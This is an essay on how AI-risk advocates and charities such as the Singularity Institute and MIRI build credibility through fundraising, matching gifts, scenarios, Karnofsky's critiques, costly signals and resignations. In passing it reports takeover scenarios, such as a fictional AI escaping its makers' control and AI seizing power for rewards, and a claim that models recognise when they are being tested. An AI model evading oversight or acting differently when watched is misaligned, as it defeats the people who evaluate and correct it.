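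This was thin evidence for so strong a conclusion, because it came from one person's acquaintances and nobody could know how interested they would have been if they had never heard of Yudkowsky. Carl Shulman, who worked with the Institute, agreed that it had done some harm of this kind but thought its overall effect on interest in the subject was positive. Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, apparently replied that people who were put off so easily were too irrational to help much. If that was his view, it was a poor one for a charity, because officials and investors can affect what happens with AI even if a boast puts them off.

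Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, made a better objection, that people are as confident as they happen to be and that changing how confident they appear is equivalent to lying. Someone else asked what Yudkowsky should say if a donor wanted to know whether the Institute did more good than anyone else. In reply, multifoliaterose said that a charity need not volunteer such opinions, and that it can be the best use of the next dollar without being the most important organisation on Earth. A person can also think a charity is probably the best choice without being sure of it.

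Audiences make it harder for speakers to be honest about how confident they are. A programmer in the discussion said that non-technical colleagues complained about how often he used "maybe" and "probably", although "it'll probably work" was an accurate description of his software. They took confidence as a sign of character. The mathematicians in the post took Yudkowsky's confidence as a sign of arrogance, so a confident tone can attract some audiences and repel others.

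Six weeks later the critic published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* (2010), which lists eight mistakes in the critic's campaign. The critic had started posting during the Institute's annual conference, when its staff were too busy to answer, and this looked hostile. The posts contained little praise, and the critic published the later ones while still angry about replies to the earlier ones. Nobody at the Institute had seen a draft, and long conversations with Shulman afterwards showed that the critic had misunderstood some of its activities. The critic had also announced very low confidence in Yudkowsky's project before giving any reasons, and without explaining that "project" meant an attempt by about a dozen people to build a safe AI, not his work as an advocate.

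In the same essay, the author replied to Nesov that a writer who gives the reasons first and the conclusion last will sound less certain than one who does the opposite, though neither has to misstate a probability. Nesov was right that a person who believes something at 90% should not claim to believe it at 50%, but he overlooked how much a writer can change the presentation without changing the number. Putting the reasons first also helps readers see exactly where they stop agreeing.

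### Matching gifts

In December 2010 Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile app startup, offered to match donations to the Singularity Institute up to a total of $125,000. The offer, announced on LessWrong as the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, would expire on 20 January. Readers posted the sums they had given, and others rewarded them with karma, the site's points for good comments. One wrote a cheque for $13,200. Another gave the entire $2,700 in a bank account and later added $850. Someone joked that the Institute had found a way to sell karma. The challenge met its target, which together with the match came to about half of the Institute's annual budget.

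One reader asked why the matching offer should appeal to a rationalist, since it seemed to mean that two rich men could spare money for the Institute but would keep it unless other people gave. Another reader replied that matching is a way to cooperate. Suppose two people would each rather keep a dollar than give it alone, but would each give a dollar if it led to a second dollar being given. If one promises to match the other, the charity gets both dollars, and both people prefer that result.

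The reasoning holds only if the matching donor would otherwise have kept the money. One commenter would have been very surprised if Tallinn and Evans had taken their money back. GiveWell declined to offer matches because the donors it knew who would have been willing to call their large gifts a match were going to give the money anyway.

Even a sincere match can mislead donors about what they achieve. Anna Salamon later asked a friend for advice about matching, and he published an edited version of his answer. Suppose Alice offers to match a dollar and Bob accepts. Each thinks they have brought in two dollars, so together they claim credit for four, but the charity has received two.

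Double counting can lead people to choose a worse charity. Suppose Carl and Denise each have a dollar to give. Charity A does three units of good per dollar and charity B does two, so normally both would give to A and do six units of good in total. Then B persuades Carl to offer to match Denise's donation. He expects his offer to bring B two dollars and do four units of good, which is more than the three he could do at A. Denise accepts for the same reason. Each believes they did more good than they would have by giving to A, but together they did four units instead of six.

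Matching also had honest uses. American tax law requires a public charity to draw a share of its money from a broad base of supporters, and one person's gifts count toward that share only up to 2% of the charity's total support over four years. Small gifts therefore allowed the Institute to accept more from its largest donors. In a later challenge, a backer made his conditional pledge of $1,100 credible by planning another use for the money. If the appeal reached only 80% of its goal, he planned to give 80% of the $1,100 and spend the rest on a party.

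The Institute used matching again in its *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012), for which eight backers put up $115,000. In 2007 the economists Dean Karlan and John List reported an experiment on matching with about 50,000 past donors to an American political nonprofit. Letters that offered a match raised 19% more on average than letters that did not. Offering three dollars for every dollar worked no better than offering one, which suggests that donors were not responding to the size of the match. In the discussion *Does donation matching work?*, someone running a match had expected studies to show an effect of perhaps 75%.

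A more candid approach may raise even more. Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul sent letters to regular visitors of the Bavarian State Opera and found that people gave most when the letter only announced that someone had already made a large gift. Visitors gave less of their own money when the letter offered to match their donations.

### May a charity that teaches reasoning use tricks?

In its 2011 appeal, the Institute told readers that now was their chance to double their impact, and it suggested $1,000 on its donation form. One LessWrong reader said the false urgency set off his "dark arts alarm bells" ("dark arts" is the site's term for persuasion that exploits mental weaknesses), but he donated anyway. Another considered the fundraising ordinary and found it funny that people who worried about the poor public image of freezing severed heads objected to it.

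The objection was more serious for the Institute than for most charities. A year later, readers discussed whether it should explain itself to donors in detail. This might convince people that it used money well, but it might also give people who donate out of warm feelings toward a charity more statements to disagree with. In that case, a short and repetitive newsletter would raise more money. One participant pointed out that the Institute also wanted to teach the public to think better, and that its fundraising should not depend on donors thinking badly.

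Salamon's friend made a similar point about charities. He said fundraisers recommend techniques that work for any organisation, including one whose programmes are useless. Those techniques fail the test because they would work as well for a false claim. He thought a charity that cared about results should prefer methods that help it only if its work is good.

A charity has a 50% chance of being useless and a 50% chance of saving a life for every $1,000. A philanthropist with $1 million could instead fund a rival that saves a life for every $4,000. Knowing little about the charity, she splits her money equally and saves 375 lives on average. If the charity shows her everything, she has a 75% chance of correctly judging which organisation is better, and she gives the whole million to the one she judges better. The charity still receives $500,000 on average, but she saves 500 lives on average,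 because more of the money arrives when its programme works.

MIRI came closer to this in 2015. It told donors what it would do at four levels of funding, from continuing its existing work at $150,000 to becoming a very different organisation at $6 million. Donors could then decide whether they wanted what additional money would pay for, and later check whether MIRI had done what it said.

### Loaded words

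A single word can make a claim more persuasive without adding evidence. In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had earlier published mathematical results about when AI would seek power, complained that researchers in his field had fooled themselves with suggestive names. He quoted an old memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who mocked programmers for calling the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott told them to call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

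Turner's most important example was "reward". In reinforcement learning, a training process scores what an AI system does and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers call the score a reward, which suggests a treat that the system wants. Turner thought an AI probably would not pursue its reward, although the reward shapes the AI. The word can make "this system wants rewards" seem true by definition once someone accepts that "this system was trained with rewards", and they can then conclude that "it will seize power to get them".

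*Danger of suggestive terminology*, another version of the essay, lists many more such terms. "Agent" suggests a will, and "shoggoth", a popular nickname for language models, comes from a fictional monster. Turner also distrusted "learning", "reasoning" and "hallucination", which make a machine sound human without making it sound dangerous. He accepted that some of these words were useful and that people sometimes need them to communicate.

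Readers who replied to *Dreams of AI alignment* mostly agreed that such words could mislead, but several rejected Turner's further claim that much of the case for accidental catastrophe rests on "a set of subtle word games". They argued about Ajeya Cotra's account of how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover. Turner thought that without the word "reward", it would be harder to justify favouring particular guesses about which goals an AI would pursue. One reader replied that the argument would be just as strong if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement".

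Another reader advised critics to challenge arguments rather than word choice. If a word leads to a bad inference, a critic should be able to replace it with a plain description and show where the reasoning fails. A third reader preferred to ask for an example. Someone who says that a powerful AI will want to take over the world might describe one that wants to make as many left shoes as possible. A sceptic could then ask whether anything like today's AI wants things in that way.

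Substitution is the most practical of these suggestions because any reader can do it. It shows whether the author has given a reason to think that trained systems pursue their rewards, though whether they do is a question for experiments. It works equally well on the other side's language. "Doomer Industrial Complex" is much less persuasive when a reader replaces "doomer" with "person who thinks AI might cause human extinction".

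### Scenarios and parables

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*. It tells the story of an imaginary AI company whose systems take over AI research. Readers can choose between two endings, and in one of them AI kills nearly everyone. Scott Alexander, who had warned eight years earlier against relying on compelling narratives, rewrote the material to make it engaging.

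AI 2027 gives two reasons for telling a story. Working out a whole sequence of events had raised questions that would otherwise have been missed, much as officers learn from playing out a war over Taiwan. Concrete predictions would also let people check later who had been right. AI 2027 promised prizes for the best rival scenarios. The story reached people who would probably not have read a technical report, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

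Gary Marcus admired the writing but thought it read like a thriller, and he feared that such stories were free advertising for companies that wanted investors to believe AGI was close. This is a real weakness of the form, whether or not the forecasts are right, because a good writer could tell an equally gripping story in which AI cures most diseases by 2027 or the AI industry goes bankrupt. The dated predictions, however, can be checked against events as the dates pass.

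Detail makes stories more convincing even when it adds no evidence. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people to estimate the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the next year. A second group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and gave higher figures, although any flood counted in the second estimate would also count in the first. Yudkowsky has cited this research to warn against detailed stories about the future.

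He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, nevertheless put one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The book explains much of its argument through parables, and its middle part follows a fictional AI called Sable that escapes its makers' control and destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares did not expect events to happen that way. They compared the problem to chess against a much stronger opponent, where a beginner can predict the result without predicting the moves. The story is for readers who follow the argument but cannot imagine how a computer program could hurt anyone.

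Several reviewers hated the tone. Adam Becker, in The Atlantic, called the book condescending and shallow, and Stephen Marche, in The New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual. Even Alexander, who took the danger seriously, thought the story of Sable sounded like needlessly dramatic science fiction. These complaints support multifoliaterose's old worry, though they don't show that the argument is wrong. A reader who finds the tone ridiculous may never get as far as the argument.

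The title is easier to defend, because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they did not mean it as hyperbole, and by Nesov's standard a softer title would have misrepresented their beliefs. Whether they have good grounds for so much confidence is a separate question.

A LessWrong writer who also thought alignment was hard suggested that the right standard depends on the audience. Sometimes the writer only had room to tell people they were in danger. But readers of the writer's own essays already knew that, and for them the writer wanted to be rigorous and correct rather than frightening. Frightened newcomers often go on to read the rigorous work, though, and if they find that someone oversimplified the danger to get their attention, they have a reason to distrust the rest.

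### From mosquito nets to AI

Critics have also accused effective altruism of a bait and switch. For example, a student joins a group to help the world's poorest people, and hears about mosquito nets and studies of how many lives they save. Some months later, her new friends urge her to work on AI. Critics object that the movement uses the trust it earned through charities with measurable results to recommend work whose results it can't measure.

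When the Centre for Effective Altruism published a new edition of the movement's introductory handbook in 2018, members objected that it gave much more space to AI and the distant future than to global poverty, which was then the cause most members supported.

Defenders reply that nobody has switched anything. Many of them first cared about poverty, compared causes as the movement had taught them to, and changed their minds, so they are offering newcomers the reasoning that persuaded them. Teachers usually start with easier examples. The poverty work is also real, since Coefficient Giving still pays for a great deal of it. Some organisations have become more open about their priorities. In 2025, for example, the careers charity 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AGI.

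The defence works for groups that tell people early where most of their effort goes. Trust in a group's advice about malaria would carry over to its advice about AI whether or not AI was dangerous, so recruiters who depend on that trust are using a symmetric method. A student who hears the organisers' priorities at the first meeting can at least ask for separate reasons to trust their advice about AI.

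Some readers have also suspected the motives of the Institute's critics. In 2010 multifoliaterose suggested that GiveWell's top charities were better choices than the Institute, and had given only to one of them. Several LessWrong readers concluded that the criticism was really an attempt to send the Institute's donors to poverty charities.

### What experiments show about fear and stories

People who worry about AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and false information, have often complained that talk of extinction distracts the public from these harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in all, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described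 its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then asked about their concerns.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout. This is good evidence that one worry does not simply replace the other in readers' minds. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. A legislature that devotes its only hearing of the month to extinction can't use it to examine biased hiring software, even if every member cares about both.

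Fear can also change what people do. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, mostly about health, with more than 27,000 participants in total. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 61st percentile. They worked better when they also told people what they could do about the threat, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they reliably backfired. An appeal about AI that ends with a donation button shares this more effective format, even if the donation wouldn't help.

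The evidence on stories and giving is weaker than fundraisers tend to assume. In a well-known 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about hunger in Africa and $1.43 for those who read both. But another team repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people in 2023 and found no such advantage for the story.

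These results may not apply to appeals about AI. An extinction that hasn't happened has no real victims like Rokia, so an advocate who wants to describe one has to invent her. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern rather than donations, while the experiments on matching offers and appeals for hungry children measured donations to other causes. None of them shows whether making people more afraid of AI makes them give more money to prevent a catastrophe.

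## How an advocate earns credibility when results cannot be measured

A donor who distrusts frightening stories may still be unable to follow the technical argument for AI risk, so she has to decide how far to trust the people who make it. Their credibility consists of the grounds she has for trusting them apart from their arguments. Most charities can earn credibility with results, such as a count of the children who sleep under donated mosquito nets. A charity that hopes to prevent an extinction decades from now has no comparable results to show.

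Credibility has three parts: competence, sincerity and candour. Suppose a mountain guide tells her party that a slope is safe. She is competent if she can read snow, sincere if she believes what she says, and candid if she also mentions that two other guides turned back that morning. A skilled and sincere guide might leave that out because she thinks her colleagues are too cautious, and her party would then cross without information they would have wanted.

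Evidence for one part of credibility is often weak evidence for the others. A guide who crosses a snow slope first has shown that she believes it is safe, but she may still be bad at judging snow.

### Karnofsky's three objections

In May 2012, two years after GiveWell's first post about the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky posted a full evaluation on LessWrong, where the Institute's supporters would see it. He had shown a draft to Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Institute since the previous November, and to several others, including Dario Amodei, Nick Beckstead and Cari Tuna. The evaluation, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, advised against donating and made three objections to the Institute's argument.

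The Institute wanted to work out how to build a "Friendly" AGI, one whose goals fit what humans want. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the Institute had built an AGI, had a formal argument that it was Friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the argument. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. Cryptographers have had decades of practice, yet they often prove that a code is secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in how they defined security. The Institute would have to get its theory right without testing it first.

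Karnofsky's best-known objection was that AGI could probably run as a tool instead of an agent. He considered Google Maps a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, but the tool explains its answer to the user, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the next step, they can leave out the code that acts. Nearly all the software he knew of could run as a tool, and he expected the same of AGI. He thought a tool AGI would be much safer and could help people work out how to build a safe agent, which might make the Institute's theory unnecessary. It bothered him that the Institute had published almost nothing about the idea.

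He also thought the Institute's scenario was too specific, because its theory would matter only if AGI arrived suddenly and in a form that fitted the theory. He thought narrower kinds of AI might first change the world so much that work done in 2012 would be useless, and he compared some of that work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He estimated a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

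Both figures were guesses, and he admitted he had no tight argument for the first. He thought the Institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would be harmful because the work encouraged people to build agents. He would have found the case strong enough to invest in if the only doubts had been about how soon AGI would come and how powerful it would be.

He also told the Institute how to change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply if its director or board had approved them.

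### Tests of the organisation

Karnofsky could not judge the Institute by results, because it was not repeating something that had worked before, and he looked for signs of general competence instead. Muehlhauser answered him point by point in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (July 2012) and conceded a good deal.

Karnofsky had read most of what the Institute had published and found no clear answer to his objections. He counted this against its competence, because an organisation that exists partly to raise awareness of a danger should be able to explain it. Muehlhauser agreed that the arguments were often vague, but said that writing out hundreds of them clearly would take people and money the Institute did not have.

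Few impressive people had endorsed the Institute's arguments. Karnofsky had watched two of its famous supporters, Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, speak at its conferences, and he thought they disagreed with its main claims. In an exchange with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn had quoted Moshe Looks, who led AGI development at Google, telling other developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Karnofsky wanted more than this. Muehlhauser conceded that endorsements were scarce and said that, as far as he knew, the Institute had not tried very hard to get any.

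Karnofsky also complained that the Institute avoided tests it might fail. Nobody would know for decades whether a theory of Friendly AI was any good, but he thought the staff could have shown their ability in the meantime by inventing something people would pay for. Muehlhauser replied that commercial products would distract the staff from the Institute's mission.

Many supporters believed that they reasoned better than other people, and the Institute was setting up a separate group to teach reasoning. Karnofsky had enjoyed Yudkowsky's Sequences, but he argued that writing good essays about rationality does not show that someone is rational, just as writing good essays about basketball does not show that someone can play. Successful companies or major awards would have impressed him more. He feared that people who thought themselves unusually rational would blame their critics' reasoning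 instead of improving their own arguments. Muehlhauser answered that rationality is only a weak predictor of success, though he admitted that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality.

In 2009 the Institute lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget. Karnofsky considered this a major failure of hiring or financial control and could find no satisfactory public explanation. Muehlhauser, who had dated the theft to 2010 in an earlier comment, explained that two former employees had taken the money and that the Institute had won court judgments requiring them to repay it all. It had so far recovered several thousand dollars. At least three staff members and a treasurer from outside the staff and board now checked the accounts regularly.

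The theft is relevant to whether the Institute would look after another donation, though not to whether AI is dangerous. The lack of a proper explanation was a reason to doubt the Institute's candour, but Karnofsky did not doubt its sincerity. He praised the staff's wish to help the world and said they cared more about being right than about being polite or conventional.

Muehlhauser made his most damaging admissions in the comments under the critique. He wrote that before September 2011 the Institute had no strategic plan, no working donor database and no list of the research problems it was trying to solve, and that it had ignored its accountant's recommendations. Most of the remedies were easy. The list of research problems took him 16 hours, and much of the rest came from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. When he phoned the Institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had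 ever asked for their advice. As an intern in the spring of 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. Yudkowsky replied that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

These admissions are evidence of candour, because a charity that tells the public such things risks losing donations. But they were less damaging to Muehlhauser than they would have been to his predecessors, since most of the failures happened before he took over. The reforms were better evidence of competence, at least at running an office, and donors could check some of them in the new monthly reports. LessWrong's users were not especially protective of the Institute, and gave Karnofsky's critique 323 points and Muehlhauser's reply 71.

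Karnofsky advised donors who cared about extinction to put their money in a fund for future grants, partly to give the Institute a reason to improve. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a gift. Muehlhauser thought reforming the Institute would be easier than replacing it, because it already had supporters and experience.

### Yudkowsky's answer about tools

Yudkowsky answered the tool objection in June 2012. He thought the word "tool" made a hard problem sound easy. Even Google Maps does not compare every possible route, and an AGI solving much harder problems would have to choose which plans to consider and how to explain them. Suppose it recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. No human can check the prediction, so the user has to trust it. If the programmers tell the AGI to prefer plans that people find understandable,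 it may favour the explanations people most readily accept, including false ones.

He also denied that software normally waits for permission. Cars correct skids without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. People let software act on its own whenever their advice isn't worth the time and effort of asking for it. He thought that deciding whether a tool was safer than an agent required the same expertise that the Institute was trying to develop.

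Muehlhauser added that safe tools would not protect anyone for long, because agents would be more powerful and people would want to build them. Even if the first six teams to develop AGI built only tools, the seventh might build an agent.

### From critic to funder

Karnofsky kept questioning the Institute after it became MIRI. In a conversation with its staff that Open Philanthropy (2013) later published, he asked whether its technical work would be useful to anyone and whether it was talking to the right community. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, and that May he announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the risk from AI would be one of its major priorities. Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant to date.

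Open Philanthropy had first tried to measure the quality of MIRI's research. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all from a mathematical programme called Agent Foundations, which studied how to design an AI that reasons reliably. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the reviews. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research mattered.

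Most reviewers found MIRI's work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the five results were what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the programme was unlikely to be useful if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

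Open Philanthropy gave MIRI the smaller sum partly because it did not fully trust its own review. Hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess the work, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also been writing about the alignment problem in depth since 2001, when very few people were interested. But Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. multifoliaterose had made a similar complaint in 2010.

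The advisers were not entirely independent. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI, so Open Philanthropy asked for newer work that he had not worked on. By the following year, he and Dario Amodei, another adviser, were sharing a house with Karnofsky.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If that was right, the disappointing reviews gave Open Philanthropy only weak evidence about the research. But it would also mean that MIRI had no practical way to demonstrate its competence to outsiders, which was Karnofsky's complaint in 2012.

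Open Philanthropy (2017) still recommended a larger grant to MIRI, $3.75 million over three years. By then, an outstanding machine learning researcher had praised one of the five results, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy was also funding more of MIRI's competitors, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement. It added $2.65 million in 2019 and about $7.7 million in 2020. In 2019 it wrote that it saw the main advantages and drawbacks much as before, so donors would have been wrong to take the growing grants as a sign that it was steadily more impressed with the research.

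Karnofsky explained his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016) and in Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He thought his biggest mistake had been about endorsements. In 2012 he had assumed that AI experts had strong arguments against the Institute but had not bothered to write them down. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people in the field and learned that many of their colleagues had little interest in the question and no particular reason for dismissing it.

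In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which presented similar arguments more carefully. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it received a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that there was an alignment problem. Karnofsky did not see any AI researcher make his argument about tools. A lack of expert endorsements is a good reason to doubt a claim that experts have studied and rejected, but most of them had not studied this one.

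He had also become less insistent on quick feedback. When he looked into the history of philanthropy, he found a surprising number of successes that had followed the original plan fairly closely. But he still preferred projects that could learn from their mistakes, and he did not think it unreasonable for others to hold his earlier views.

Karnofsky considered whether stubbornness or a wish to avoid low-status company had delayed his change of mind. He did not feel that they had, but Kunda's account of motivated reasoning implies that he would not have felt it even if they had. A sceptic could equally suspect that motivated reasoning shaped his later views, since by 2016 he had spent years getting to know people who believed in the danger from AI.

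### Tools and agents since 2012

The first popular chatbots worked much as Karnofsky had imagined. They displayed an answer and left the user to decide what to do with it. Developers then connected the same models to web browsers, email and programming software, and people now let AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision.

He was right that programmers can separate the calculation from the action. In a typical agent, the model proposes a step and a fairly simple program carries it out, so a company could require a person to approve every step. Many companies don't, because waiting for approval would use up most of the time the agent saves. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had predicted roughly this.

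Karnofsky had also expected a tool's reasoning to be easy to inspect. By 2016 he had conceded that deep learning made such inspection extremely hard, and that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool.

His objection that the Institute's scenario was too specific has held up better. The Institute was right to expect agents, but it prepared for a different kind from the ones companies have built with deep learning. MIRI's early theory has had little influence on how companies train today's AI, and in 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research.

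### Costly signals

A donor who cannot judge an advocate's competence can still look for evidence of sincerity. One form of evidence is a costly signal, which is conduct that would be a burden to someone who did not believe the claim. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 by arguing that employers can infer something from a degree even if the student learned nothing useful, as long as less able students find it harder to get one.

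A sacrifice is a good signal of sincerity only if it is harder for people who are pretending. A low salary at an AI safety charity is a poor signal, because plenty of people who do not fear AI would accept one for interesting work among friends. Spending all of one's retirement savings would be a better signal, because only someone who is sure that nobody will live to retire would consider it a small sacrifice.

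### Bets on the end of the world

Rationalists often ask people to bet on their beliefs, but someone who bets on human extinction cannot collect if they win. In January 2017 Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan got round this by having Caplan pay Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not wiped out humanity by 1 January 2030.

The bet is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which the borrower need not repay if humanity is extinct by 2030. How much it reveals about Yudkowsky's beliefs depends on the interest rate he could have got elsewhere. Someone who can borrow at 2% above inflation should accept these terms only if they think the chance of extinction by 2030 is above about 35%, but for someone who would otherwise pay 5% above inflation, a 6% chance is enough. A person with expensive credit card debt should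 take the money even if they think AI is harmless. With only $100 at stake, either man might also have agreed for fun.

Ned Augenblick and other economists ran a similar test in 2011 on followers of Harold Camping, an American radio preacher who had announced that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May. They offered each follower either $5 immediately or a larger sum, up to $500, after that date. Nearly all took the $5. Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect the Second Coming but had not set a date for it, were generally willing to wait for the larger payment. Camping's followers sincerely believed his prediction, even though it was false.

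### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

A funder can risk money on its opinions by offering to pay people who change them. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation that Nick Beckstead ran with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070. It offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that moved this estimate, or its forecasts of when AGI would arrive, far enough in either direction. FTX went bankrupt that November before the contest closed, the fund's staff resigned, and nobody won the prize.

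Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and awarded $225,000 to six essays. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish shared one of the two first prizes for an argument about interest rates. People who expect AI to kill them soon, or to make them very rich, have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. Long-term rates, adjusted for inflation, were low, which suggested that investors expected neither outcome within about 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing against some researchers' claim that human evolution is evidence that an AI's abilities would suddenly outgrow its good behaviour.

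Most of the other winners also argued that the danger was smaller or more distant than many advocates believed. Open Philanthropy was clearly willing to pay for criticism, but it is much less clear that the criticism changed its views. The judges said they did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and the funder did not announce new probabilities. Its spending on technical AI safety more than tripled between 2024 and 2025.

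This kind of prize is a weaker signal than a bet, because the funder decides for itself whether it has lost. It can admire an essay, pay out money it has already set aside, and keep making the same grants. The signal would be stronger if the funder promised to redirect some of its grants whenever an independent panel found an entry convincing.

### Resignations

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares, but his refusal was still a costly signal because he did not know that would happen.

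Jacob Coxon also gave up shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had been there for four months, and employees had to stay for six before any shares vested. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts. Its headline credited him with three years at Anthropic, though he had spent most of that time at OpenAI.

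Coxon used the sacrifice to answer people who think AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, which might lose value if his warning led to strict regulation, or gain value if it damaged only Anthropic.

Goertzel accepted that Coxon was frightened but disputed the story that he was a programmer whose work had opened his eyes. He reported that in 2021 Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics. The college had reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. Goertzel also reported that Coxon received a scholarship of $20,159 from Good Ventures in 2022, though he called the exact figure "online gossip". Coxon had told Time that he hoped to do work like that of the group behind *AI 2027*.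 Goertzel concluded that Coxon had joined the AI companies as a committed believer who wanted to change them from within, and had then timed his exit for the greatest effect.

A fellowship at a college that took a grant is a weak link to a movement, and the scholarship is stronger evidence only if the records are right. Even if Goertzel is right about all of it, Coxon's history makes him look more sincere, because someone who has feared AI for five years is unlikely to be inventing the fear now. But it also makes his resignation less informative about Anthropic, because a researcher who was already worried might have left whatever he saw, whereas one who became terrified while working there has probably seen something alarming. Coxon could also have given up the shares to help his career, since doing so makes a person who plans to warn the public about AI more credible, and Mills's headline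 was about the shares.

Coxon's account of Anthropic was fairly mild. He had not seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He said the company's fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and could help justify pushing ahead. He also said AI models now routinely recognised when people were testing them. Readers can check that claim without trusting him, because several companies and outside researchers have published evidence of it.

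Coxon's most widely read claim was that AI's own developers sincerely fear it "could kill us all" before 2030. Because the claim is about whether other people are sincere, a costly signal is useful evidence for it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger was still working there and had little to gain by embarrassing his employer. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that at least some of the people building AI are afraid of it.

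It is much easier to tell that researchers fear a danger than to infer from their fear that the danger is real. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. Suppose also that 30% of the researchers who work on it will come to fear it if it is real, and 15% will if it is not, because the arguments are persuasive and some of them took the job because they were already worried. A reader who picks one of these researchers at random and learns for certain that he is afraid should raise her estimate to about 18%. She should not raise it further if he then gives up a fortune, because she already knew that he was sincere. To do that, she would need some reason to think that his fears match real dangers more reliably than his colleagues' do, such as a record of predictions that came true.

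## What counts as evidence for a danger that has not happened

A donor who knows that some AI researchers are afraid of AI would still want evidence about AI itself. AI has never caused human extinction, and no one would survive to study it if it did. Advocates and critics have argued since 2010 about what other evidence she should accept.

### "A castle in the air"

Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, asked why outsiders should believe the Singularity Institute. He could follow much of the reasoning on the site and granted that it was consistent. But the estimates seemed to support one another, and he could find no peer review or outside examination of them. He called this a "castle in the air". He also compared unsupported inference to debt, and thought that anyone who built a movement on the likelihood of superhuman AI already owed some other kind of evidence for it.

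Internal consistency is weak evidence that a danger is real, since a good fantasy novel is also consistent. Kruel feared that the Institute's supporters were changing their beliefs in response to events they had only imagined. He admitted that the fault might lie in his own education, and said he donated to the Institute himself.

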